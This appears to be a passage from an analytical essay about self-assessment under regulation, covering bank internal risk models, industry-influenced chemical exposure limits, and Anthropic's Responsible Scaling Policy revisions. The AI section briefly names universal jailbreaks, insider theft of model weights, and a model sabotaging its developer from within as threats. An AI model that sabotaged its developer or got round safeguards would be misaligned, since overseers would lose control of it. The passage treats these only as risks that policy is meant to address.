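| Capital per euro, K | 7.39% | 6.62% |
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 82.78% |
| Capital on the loan | €738,500 | €662,200 |

Both risk weights match those in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, an annex to the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006). The lower estimate saves the bank about €76,000 of capital, or 10%. The proportional saving is larger for safer borrowers, because the risk-weight curve is steepest there. Cutting an estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% lowers the risk weight from 29.65% to 19.65% and the capital required by about a third.

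Differences this small are hard to detect. A bank with 1,000 borrowers like those in the example would expect 10 defaults a year if the first analyst were right and seven or eight if the second were. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that large in any one year, and defaults tend to cluster in recessions, which makes a single year even less informative.

Under the "foundation" version of the rules, the bank estimated only the probability of default (PD) and took the other main inputs from the regulator. Under the "advanced" version, it also estimated loss given default (LGD) and exposure at default (EAD). This gave the bank more influence over its capital requirement (K), because K is proportional to LGD, so reducing LGD by a quarter reduces the required capital by a quarter.

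Banks' numbers also influenced the part of the formula that the Basel Committee had reserved for itself. For household loans, the committee chose values of R, the correlation, that would roughly reproduce both supervisors' records of past losses and the capital that large international banks had calculated for themselves. Using the banks' figures may have been sensible, given how little other data existed, but it means the official formula was partly fitted to the amount of capital banks already thought they needed.

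### How much honest banks disagree

Two competent banks can estimate the same company's risk differently because they have different lending histories, choose different statistical methods and may know different things about the borrower. Differences between their estimates therefore do not by themselves show bias.

The Basel Committee measured this variation in 2013 by having banks assess the same exposures. *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), which covered trading risk, found that modeling choices were an important source of differences. For *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), which covered lending, the committee used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks and had 32 of them assess common sovereign, bank and corporate borrowers. Up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in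 what the banks held. The rest came from differences in how banks and their supervisors applied the rules, which could move a 10% capital ratio at the outlying banks by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

The outliers on the cautious side matter because comparing banks with each other cannot distinguish bias from honest disagreement unless researchers also know which banks stood to gain. If every bank had understated its risk to the same degree, the exercise would have shown close agreement. If only some had, the spread would have looked much like honest disagreement.

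Research from the Federal Reserve Board suggests that much of the variation in banks' default probabilities does not come from banks skewing their estimates in their own favor. It compared nine banks that held shares of the same syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. The banks often disagreed, but only a few were consistently above or below the median bank. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, found that lenders disagreed more about larger loans, and that borrowers paid higher interest when lenders' models disagreed. Lenders apparently treated part of the disagreement as real uncertainty that they should charge for, but the paper also attributes some of it to banks' incentives.

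### Whether the errors favored the banks

The way Germany introduced Basel II let economists compare loans under different capital rules at the same bank. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 large ones adopted internal models, and they moved their loans over in stages as supervisors approved each model. For several years, each of these banks therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements still followed fixed weights. The banks reported default probabilities for both groups, and the central bank's credit register recorded which borrowers then defaulted.

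Between 2008 and 2012, banks estimated an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the new rules, and 2.6% of them defaulted within a year. For loans still under fixed weights, where the estimates had no effect on capital, the estimate was 2.6% and the default rate was 2.2%. The loans that banks estimated to be safer therefore defaulted more often. A severe recession at the start of the period might explain why estimates were too low overall, but not why the same banks did better on loans under fixed weights. The gap also persisted in every year of the recovery.

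Averages could have hidden differences between the two groups of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of the 45 banks at once, where one bank had moved the loan to the new rules and the other had not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year. The estimates from banks that had moved the loan, which counted toward capital, were 22% to 29% lower than the other banks' estimates. Correcting an error of that size would have raised the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

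Banks underestimated default rates most where doing so saved the most capital. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. In the riskiest quarter, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Replacing the estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required on the unsecured part of these portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%. That figure is rough because the actual rates cover five years that began with a financial crisis and are not long-run averages.

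The bank models that supervisors had approved were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, as we would expect if supervisors approved the best ones first. They ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall level of risk. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have correctly concluded that the banks were skilled modelers, but would have missed the underestimate.

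Banks charged higher interest rates on average for loans under the new rules, 8.8% against 7.9%, even though they had reported those loans as safer. The difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that lending staff understood the risk better than the reported numbers implied. However, the economists had to infer interest rates from companies' accounts and repayment patterns, which they could do for only a small fraction of the loans. Interest rates can also reflect things other than the chance of default.

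Estimates can also be too low without anybody shading them. Suppose several banks assess a company honestly and their models disagree. The most optimistic bank will offer the best terms and win the loan, so the estimate that reaches the register will tend to be too low. Economists call this the winner's curse. The timing of the German errors partly fits this explanation, because they were concentrated in loans made after the reform, and banks did not lower their estimates on existing loans when the new rules began to apply. But the timing also fits careful, deliberate shading, since a sudden cut on existing loans would have drawn supervisors' attention. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates are evidence against a wholly unconscious explanation, but they explicitly do not accuse the banks of fraud.

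### Whether underreporting followed the need for capital

A lower risk estimate greatly benefits a bank close to its regulatory capital minimum but does little for one with plenty of capital. If incentives cause the errors, the errors should grow as capital runs short. Honest differences in method should not produce this pattern.

This test is possible in the United States because regulators collect each bank's risk estimates for the same large syndicated loans. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses reports from 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013, covering 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. It compares each bank's estimate of the probability of default with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

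Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Each one-percentage-point decrease in a bank's capital ratio was associated with reported default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower, and across whole portfolios the gap between weak and strong banks reached about one percentage point. A gap that large would change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third. The pattern also appeared within individual banks over time, so it can't be explained by some banks always being more relaxed about risk. It was stronger for loans that made up a larger part of the bank's portfolio, and for loans to private companies, because outsiders have less information with which to contradict the bank.

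Plosser and Santos also compared the estimates with the interest rates banks charged. The estimates of banks with little capital explained those rates less well, perhaps because staff priced loans using information they left out of the estimates. Plosser and Santos found that some banks reported lower risk than others, but they did not test whose estimates better predicted defaults. Some of the banks were also in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, so their incentive was to prepare favorable models for later use.

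Models of trading risk can be checked more quickly, because a bank learns every day whether it has lost more than its model predicted. Regulators had let banks model this risk since the 1990s, a decade before they did the same for loans. The standard measure, value at risk, is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A reckless bank and a careful one should exceed it equally often if both report their risk accurately, so honesty can be tested separately from caution.

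*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. Losses should exceed an accurate model's estimate on 1% of trading days, or 0.63 times in a 63-day quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 of these breaches a quarter before the crisis, when they were overstating their risk, and 1.52 between 2007 and 2009. The average over the whole period was 0.54, which makes their models look sound and even slightly conservative.

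A typical (one standard deviation) fall in a bank's equity was followed by 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit all banks at once. A bank that was unprepared for the crisis might still have lost equity and then repeatedly had larger trading losses than it expected, without intending to underreport.

They used the penalty system to address this objection. Regulators count a bank's breaches over the past year. Up to four leave it in a "green" zone, while five to nine put it in a "yellow" zone, where it faces more scrutiny and must multiply its value at risk by a higher number to calculate its capital. A bank with four breaches therefore has a stronger reason to avoid another than a bank with five, which has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the line had almost five times as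 many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to change so abruptly between four breaches and five, so this is fairly good evidence that incentives affected reporting.

International data show a similar pattern. Mariathasan and Merrouche followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010 and found that average risk weights fell by 2.9 percentage points once supervisors approved a bank's models. For the average bank, this was equivalent to raising its capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points. The fall alone is weak evidence of bias, because the Basel Committee had set slightly lower requirements under the new approach to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. But the fall was larger at weakly capitalized banks, in countries where the law gave supervisors less power, and where supervisors had many model-using banks to oversee, which suggests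 bias. Among banks that later failed, reported risk rose before the failure at those that had not adopted internal models, but fell at weakly capitalized banks that had.

Each of these studies has a different alternative explanation, and all of those explanations would have to be true for incentives to have played no part. The economists studied different countries and kinds of risk, used different benchmarks, and repeatedly found lower reported risk where banks most needed capital. Much of the variation in reported risk between banks still reflects honest differences. The evidence supports a bias that grows with the stakes, but gives little support to the idea that practitioners always understate risk.

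### Why approval did not prevent it

Supervisors had hundreds of models to examine and looked at them one at a time. Behn and colleagues could see the whole register, which gave them far more defaults to study. They also knew the interest rates banks were charging, which the supervisors did not. Underreporting could therefore have continued for years without anyone in the agencies deliberately ignoring it.

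Capture is also possible. The largest banks gained the most from the reform, and banks that adopted models expanded their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. But Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with either an overwhelmed supervisor or a captured one, and they offer no evidence to distinguish the two. As with American supervision before the crisis, the decisions alone are not enough to establish whether cultural capture played a part.

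Supervisors could write the models instead. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would work, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to influence it. If an official model underestimated the risk of lending to a certain kind of company, banks would lend more to such companies. This concern is reasonable, but the problem is smaller than the one they found, because banks could choose borrowers to suit the model but could no longer choose the risk estimates too.

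Giving banks more freedom does not look promising either. Reported risk differed more from actual losses for loans under the advanced approach, where banks estimated more of the inputs, than for loans under the foundation approach.

### The output floor and the banks' objections

Regulators eventually limited how much a bank could gain from its models. They had reason to act, because average risk weights at Europe's 50 largest banking groups fell significantly between 2008 and 2014 while credit risk was rising in most countries, according to VoxEU. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing internal models for some kinds of lending, including loans to financial institutions. The final agreement, in December 2017, was milder. It let banks keep using models for most loans, but restricted the advanced approach, raised the minimum default probability a bank could use for a company from 0.03%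 to 0.05%, and introduced an output floor.

The output floor requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what they would be under the regulator's standard weights. Suppose the standard weights give a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, so its minimum capital at 8% rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Supervisors can apply the floor without finding the error in any model or showing that anyone intended it.

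The floor catches only large gaps. If a bank lent only to companies with a standard weight of 100%, on the terms of the worked example, the floor would take effect once the bank's average estimate fell to between 0.5% and 0.75%. If an analyst lowered every estimate from 1% to 0.75%, the bank would stay above the floor and keep the whole saving.

Banks object that a floor discards information about risk. Once the floor binds, replacing a risky loan with a safer one may no longer reduce the capital requirement, which recreates the incentive that discredited the 1988 weights. A bank with a safe portfolio also has to hold as much capital as a riskier bank with the same total under the standard rules. This is a real drawback, and the German evidence that approved models ranked borrowers well suggests that the information has value. But the same evidence shows that banks set their overall risk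 estimates too low, and a floor limits how far low estimates can reduce capital. Banks can also still use their models to choose and price loans when the floor binds.

The industry has also defended the models' record. According to the IEA, a British free-market think tank, the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, argued in a paper that internal models could not have caused the 2008 crisis because most banks began using them only that year. This is a good defense of the loan models against that charge, but trading models were already in use, and the timing does not answer the later evidence of underreporting.

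Adoption of the floor has been slow. The European Union began applying it in January 2025 at 50%, raised it to 55% for 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use a lower standard weight of 65% for companies without a credit rating if the bank estimates the default probability at no more than 0.5%. This concession means that the bank's own estimates still affect the floor, which was supposed to limit their influence. Britain postponed its version to January 2027, partly because of uncertainty about what the United States would do.

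The United States already had a stricter limit, because a 2010 law led regulators to hold the largest banks to minimum capital ratios under the standard weights as well as under their own models. In 2023 American regulators proposed ending the use of banks' own models for credit risk, but they never adopted that plan. On March 19, 2026, they issued a new package of proposals covering banks of all sizes. Lawyers at Simpson Thacher still described them as proposals in an April article published by Columbia Law School.

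### How AI evaluations compare

An AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position as a bank that estimates its own borrowers' risk of default. Each knows the most about what it is measuring, does the measuring itself and loses out if the result is bad. But the developer usually has more discretion. Under Basel II, public authorities decided how often a bank's losses could be allowed to exceed its capital, and they set the formula that turned its risk estimates into a capital requirement. Most AI companies make the equivalent choices themselves, so even an unbiased test result would constrain them less than an unbiased default estimate constrains a bank.

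Banks' risk estimates can also be checked against actual defaults. The German data alone contain more than 6,000 defaults among loans under internal models, enough to reveal an error that would not show up in one bank's results for one year. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused with the help of AI. If a company judged that a model added a one-in-a-million chance of a successful biological attack when the true figure was one in 10,000, years without an attack would be consistent with both numbers.

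This contrast applies more to the estimate of harm than to the test of capability. A loan default takes months or years to appear, but a second team with adequate access and skill can give the same AI model the same task the next day and see whether it succeeds. In that respect, capability tests are easier to check than credit models. But even a flawless repeat of the test would not show how many attackers there are or how often they would succeed, and the estimate of harm depends on both.

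Banking also suggests where to look for bias. Banks estimated their risk accurately, or even too cautiously, when nothing depended on the estimates or when they had plenty of capital, but they underestimated it as reporting it accurately became more expensive. This is another reason to infer little from AI companies' precautionary decisions in 2025, which required only extra safeguards. Decisions would reveal more about bias if safeguards were not ready, a rival was about to release a similar model and the test results were ambiguous.

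An AI company makes far fewer of these decisions than a bank, and they attract more attention. A German bank could skew thousands of estimates slightly without anyone noticing, while a decision about whether a leading model has crossed a threshold may be reported around the world. Publicity might discourage bias, but only if outsiders can tell whether the decision was right.

The closest equivalent of the output floor would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain size or general level of ability, whatever the developer's own tests found. It would share the banking floor's weakness, because some harmless models would carry unnecessary protections. It would also be harder to set, because bank regulators could base their standard weights on decades of losses, while those choosing AI safeguards would have to rely largely on judgment, much of it from the same industry practitioners.

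## Workplace chemical limits set by industrial hygienists

American limits on chemicals in workplace air came largely from practitioners' judgment. Industrial hygienists measure and control health hazards at work, and their association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), publishes a yearly list of Threshold Limit Values, each of which is a concentration of a substance in the air. According to its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, ACGIH believes that nearly all workers could breathe air at the limit day after day, over a working lifetime, without harm to their health. Researchers have compared the limits with recorded illness and with the concentrations already common in factories, so it is possible to test which of the two the limits followed.

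### The committee and how its list became law

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association, despite its name. Its first members were federal, state and local officials. Academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, reports that a 1942 table of 63 substances carried a warning not to read the figures as recommended safe concentrations. By 1968 the list covered about 400 chemicals.

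The committee's members were unpaid. One member drafted the written case for a limit, which ACGIH calls its documentation, and the others reviewed it, often at a meeting that covered 20 or 30 substances. In the late 1980s the committee had $30,000 a year and spent most of it on travel.

ACGIH intended its limits for hygienists, who would use their own judgment in applying them. But in 1968 the federal government wrote that year's list into its rules for government contractors. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 included a one-time provision for adopting existing standards, which the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to make almost the whole list enforceable. West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden also based their lists on ACGIH's.

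### Evidence from the companies

The committee depended on companies for data because few others had any. The US federal government did not regulate hazards in general industry until 1971, state agencies had little money or power, and university researchers relied on companies for funding and access to plants. Herbert Stokinger, the government toxicologist who chaired the committee, repeatedly asked companies for their records. In 1969 he called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic".

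A year later, the committee began adding consultants from industry. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, report that toxicologists from Dow Chemical joined first, followed by an industrial hygienist from DuPont. ACGIH said that consultants did not officially vote, but the committee gave them the main responsibility for drafting limits on their own employers' products. In a later article, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) counted more than 40 Dow products assigned to one Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson, and 20 DuPont products assigned to DuPont employees.

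For the 1988 study, Castleman and Ziem read the documentation for every chemical on the 1986 list, just under 600 in all. They judged that unpublished company communications had been important for 104 limits and were the only basis for 15 of those. They acknowledged that other experts would have identified a slightly different set. They tried to obtain the communications from companies, ACGIH and government files, but found far less than half. Stokinger told them he had received some of the information by telephone.

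Some of this evidence was very weak. The documentation for zinc stearate, a dust used in rubber making, cited many years of industry experience without ill effects, but the company that supplied the statement later said that nobody had done an organized study. For another chemical, the documentation reported that none of six rats had died in a DuPont test but omitted that all six had testicular atrophy. Castleman and Ziem could not tell whether DuPont had told the committee about the atrophy.

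In a 1975 letter, Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and longtime committee member, complained that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action. If he was right, ignorance cannot explain the high recommendations, because the companies were using stricter figures themselves. However, Elkins was one angry member writing on his retirement, and he did not say how many such cases there were.

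### From evidence to a limit: vinyl chloride

Manufacturers use vinyl chloride gas to make PVC plastic. In the early 1960s the workplace exposure limit was 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1961 Torkelson and two Dow colleagues published animal tests that showed effects at 100 ppm, and they recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The committee proposed that figure a few years later.

In February 1966 Stokinger discussed the proposal with 50 company representatives, who told him that industrial experience suggested 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson, whose tests had supported 50 ppm, suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee put off the change. The 500 ppm limit was therefore still on the list when the list became law. In 1971 the committee lowered its own limit to 200 ppm, after Dow reported liver problems in workers who had breathed about 300 ppm together with a small amount of a related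 chemical.

In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer, and that animals had developed similar tumors at 50 ppm. OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm that year. The industry met the limit and soon resumed growing. The committee did not adopt a new value until 1977, when it chose 5 ppm.

The cancer findings came after the 1966 decision, so it would be unfair to judge the committee by them. But the committee already had evidence of harm to animals at 100 ppm, and it kept a limit of 500 ppm based on unpublished experience. Practitioners had supplied both the best evidence for a strict limit and the reason for not adopting it. The companies may have meant that 50 ppm was unnecessary or that they could not achieve it, but ten years later they were complying with a limit of 1 ppm.

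### Comparing the limits with illness and with factory air

In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) examined the whole list of limits rather than a single chemical, which could be an unlucky case. They reviewed the human studies that ACGIH had cited and kept those that reported how much of a substance was in the air, how many people breathed it and how many had the effect the limit was supposed to prevent. They did this for the 1976 list and then for the 1986 list, where they used only groups exposed at or below the limits.

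| | 1976 list | 1986 list |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people | 158 | 72 |
| Share affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| r² between exposure relative to the limit and share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r² between the limit and the exposures in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The r² figures are the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. The corresponding correlation coefficients are 0.07 and 0.41 for illness, and 0.51 and 0.78 for exposure. If a limit marks the point where harm begins, groups far above it should contain many more affected people than groups below it. In the 1976 data, a group's position relative to the limit was almost unrelated to how many of its members were affected. But the limits did follow the concentrations researchers had measured, and a typical limit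 was within a factor of two of the average.

Most groups had only about ten people, while a single group of 1,182 workers who handled the explosive tetryl made up over 40% of everyone at or below the 1976 limits. Only 4% of these workers were affected, and without them the overall share affected would rise from 17% to 27%. But many of the recorded effects were as mild as a sore throat. The figure of 0.61 is also probably too high, because including only exposures at or below the limits makes exposures and limits rise and fall together to some extent.

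Limits set by a committee that cared only about health could also have correlated somewhat with exposure, if plants already handled the more dangerous chemicals at lower concentrations. Roach and Rappaport's comparison of 28 limits with the studies behind them is better evidence. For 21 of the substances, researchers had reported harmful effects below the limit, sometimes decades earlier. For example, ACGIH set the limit for chlorine dioxide at 0.1 ppm to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but in a study that ACGIH itself cited, 7 of 12 workers had slight bronchitis at lower concentrations.

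Roach and Rappaport concluded that most limits were a compromise between health and what industry could practically do, weighted strongly toward industry. They could not observe the committee's reasoning, and they called its exact motives a matter of conjecture.

### How a limit settles where industry already is

Stokinger himself described part of the reasoning in a 1968 paper. He wrote that a decade or two of industrial experience could support "realistic" limits without large safety factors, which he thought led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". He worked for the US Public Health Service and publicly scolded companies for withholding data, so it seems unlikely that industry had bought him.

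His approach could still produce a feasibility-based limit, set at what industry could already meet. The evidence came from working plants, so it described the concentrations at which they already ran. If company doctors saw no obvious illness at 100 ppm, then 100 ppm looked safe, and nobody learned whether workers would have been healthier at 10. Slow diseases were easy to miss. When DuPont studied cancer among workers who had handled dimethyl sulfate, a suspected carcinogen, it did not follow those who had retired or left. Even if everyone acted in good faith, a committee could use evidence like this to set a limit near current practice. Plants could then meet the limit without changing much and go on producing records at the same concentration.

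The limit for lead seems to have followed feasibility more openly. From 1946 it was 0.15 milligrams per cubic meter of air, and ACGIH's documentation later acknowledged that many industries found this difficult to achieve. In 1957 the committee raised it to 0.20, explaining that long experience with the old limit had shown no harmful absorption of lead. That experience would be little evidence that 0.20 was safe, unless plants had been exceeding the old limit. In 1968 an international commission recommended 0.15. Committee members met the car and lead industries in 1970, and a General Motors hygienist told them that his company already used 0.15 as its guideline. The committee then returned to 0.15. The international recommendation may have mattered more than the meeting, but the limit rose when companies struggled to meet it and fell once at least one large company had met the lower figure.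 OSHA set its limit at 0.05 in 1978, a figure that ACGIH's 1986 documentation still rejected.

American law requires OSHA to consider feasibility when it sets limits. Roach and Rappaport objected that ACGIH presented its own limits as health-based, and they doubted that a few volunteers could judge what was feasible in every industry that used a chemical. Castleman and Ziem pointed to Norway, where the authorities left the evidence review to scientists and treated the choice of limit as a political decision that also reflected cost. Separating the two steps lets outsiders challenge claims about feasibility, which is harder when those claims are presented as part of a claim about health.

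None of this shows that developers set AI thresholds in the same way. When a threshold matches current practice, the developer may have written the threshold to fit its safeguards or improved its safeguards to meet the threshold, and we can tell which only from the order of events. Developers also sometimes argue from feasibility in public, where critics can test the argument. Anthropic, for example, says that some levels of security are not yet achievable.

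### The case for the hygienists

According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, ACGIH rejected both critiques as inaccurate. Its defenders can also point out that practitioners often had the only data. If the committee had refused company evidence, many chemicals would have had no limit or one based on guesswork. This is a good reason to use the evidence, but a weaker reason to let a company's employee draft the limit for the company's own product.

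Defenders also stress that the limits were guidelines. ACGIH's yearly booklet warned that a small percentage of workers might feel discomfort at or below a limit, and that a smaller percentage might become ill. The committee had long thought it infeasible to protect the most susceptible people. These warnings make the charge of a broken promise less fair, though most readers would take "a small percentage" to mean fewer than one worker in six or seven. The limits were also no longer just guidelines once they became law, and manufacturers cited them in court to argue that they could not have foreseen an injury.

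Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011) make the fullest defense of the limits in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*. Much of their wording also appears in the ILO Encyclopaedia, so the two sources are not really independent. They argue that a numerical limit gave engineers and managers a target, that major American companies usually lowered exposures when a limit was about to fall, and that millions of people avoided serious harm as a result. They concede that the early limits are harder to defend for chemicals later found to cause cancer. They and the critics can both be right, because they compare the limits with having none, whereas the critics compared them with what the evidence would have supported.

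Stricter official limits might not have protected more people. The Soviet Union set many of its limits low enough to prevent even reversible effects, but there is little evidence that its factories met them. The US government was also slow to set limits. Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly, an environmental newsletter, reported that OSHA set only 12 new limits of its own in about 20 years, while the ACGIH committee tightened 234 and added 168.

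### Conflict-of-interest rules and later limits

ACGIH's first response to the criticism was weak. Members who suspected they had a conflict of interest were to discuss it with the chair, but they did not have to disclose consulting income, even to ACGIH. The association also removed the unpublished company communications from its documentation. But as Castleman and Ziem showed, it did not review the limits that had relied on those communications, so the companies' influence remained and was harder to see.

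ACGIH's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000) strengthened the rules by requiring members and consultants to declare financial ties and strong intellectual positions in writing. A member with a conflict may have to stay out of a decision or resign, and ACGIH dismisses anyone who fails to disclose a relevant one. However, the declarations are confidential and the committees deliberate in private. ACGIH's *Operations Manual Threshold Limit Values (TLV®) for Chemical Substances Committee* (2020) requires a simple majority of members to come from universities or government, which still allows almost half to come from industry. It also tells the committee to use peer-reviewed research whenever possible. ACGIH's *Committees* page bars members from discussing limits under development with interested parties, so a meeting like the one in 1966 would now break the rules. In a statement on OSHA's *Permissible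 Exposure Limits* page, ACGIH says it bases its limits solely on health and does not consider feasibility.

The committee had begun proposing larger cuts before any of these rules existed. *Threshold Limit Values, Permissible Exposure Limits, and Feasibility* (Rappaport, 1993) examined 27 substances whose limits the committee planned to change in 1991–92. The median reduction was by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 between 1946 and 1988, and by a factor of 7.5 between 1989 and 1991. The timing suggests that public criticism may have had an effect. But the tougher approach appeared only for carcinogens, and better measurement and control technology had made low concentrations easier to achieve, so the new limits may still have been based on what was feasible.

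Most limits on the list were old, with a median age of 16.5 years in 1991–92. The legal limits were even older, because OSHA was still enforcing many values from 1968. In 1989 it tried to replace them with ACGIH's 1987 values for about 350 substances, although the government's research institute for workplace health had criticized 98 of ACGIH's limits as too weak. The main chemical manufacturers' association supported the change, but other industry groups sued. In 1992 a court struck down the new limits, and the old ones came back into force.

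## Anthropic's capability thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 and has publicly explained most of the changes. A change could reflect something the company had learned, pressure from competitors, or a wish to escape an inconvenient requirement. If Anthropic was learning, we would expect new evidence to precede the changes and some changes to make the policy stricter. If it was responding to competitors, we would expect it to keep its commitments where competition was not a factor. Convenience is the most likely explanation when Anthropic loosened a requirement just before having to meet it. Even then, the timing is imperfect evidence, because people often find the faults in a rule when they first have to apply it.

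The newest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

### AI Safety Levels and the early revisions

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed some ability to act on their own. Anthropic had to put a level's protections in place before going ahead with a model at that level. It had not yet worked out ASL-4 but promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

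In Version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic redefined "ASL" to mean only a set of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine which set applied. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It demoted an older threshold, for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help, to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests but no longer automatically trigger stronger protections.

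Some of the other changes loosened requirements that Anthropic had just failed to meet. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version allowed six months. The first version had also required a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to show such a margin, and version 2.0 replaced the margin with informal estimates. The company's reasons were sensible, since frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing and nobody knew how to predict the margin with confidence. It also disclosed the failures voluntarily. But the changes brought the requirements into line with existing practice, much as had happened with the hygienists' limit for lead.

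With version 2.1 in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests one level ahead, saying that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in levels. It first used ASL-3 less than two months later, when the tests for ASL-4 would have been due. However, version 2.1 also added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, so the company was still planning for more dangerous models.

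### Insiders and the first use of ASL-3

ASL-3 had a deployment standard, meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Among employees, the security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

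Anthropic explained the change by arguing that a biological catastrophe would require many people to get hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal the weights. At the research threshold, Anthropic was worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which would not require anyone to steal it.

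This argument has a gap, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everybody the unguarded model. It also includes no evidence that was new in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the later rewrite of the policy, gives a different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of his colleagues had believed that the standard required protection even against skilled technical staff with authorized access. He calls that goal unrealistic in the time they had. Others had always understood the standard to require less. Karnofsky thinks the company probably met the weaker requirement even without its main security project, a set of limits on how fast data could leave its network.

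Some staff saw version 2.2 as a clarification, while others thought it weakened a requirement that the company was about to miss. Of all the revisions, this one has the most evidence that convenience played a part. Anthropic made the change days before the standard applied, and the person best placed to know considered the stricter reading unachievable. A disinterested body might also have exempted insiders, since the extra risk may have been small. But Anthropic presented the exemption as a conclusion about threats and did not mention feasibility, so outsiders had no reason to ask what a few more months of work could have achieved.

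### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and required it to pause if those measures were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, ended that commitment. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals in one column and what the whole industry should do in another. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

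The most demanding security requirement is in the industry column, where Anthropic recommends protection roughly in line with Security Level 4 at the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. This is the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND. A developer at that level could probably stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers. In its own column for automated research, Anthropic promises ambitious security research projects but does not promise that they will reach any particular level.

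The official reason is the collective action problem described earlier, in which a developer that pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. If competition was the real reason, the company should still be willing to pause when it has no close competitor. In version 3.4, it does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match them or wait. The commitment to pause now applies mainly in these two cases, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either.

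Competition explains the security change less well. Protecting a model's weights is still useful when a rival's weights are exposed, though less so if a thief could steal an equally good model elsewhere. Competition mainly changes how much Anthropic would lose by delaying, so the collective action argument here depends on the judgment that Anthropic could not reach Level 4 without falling behind.

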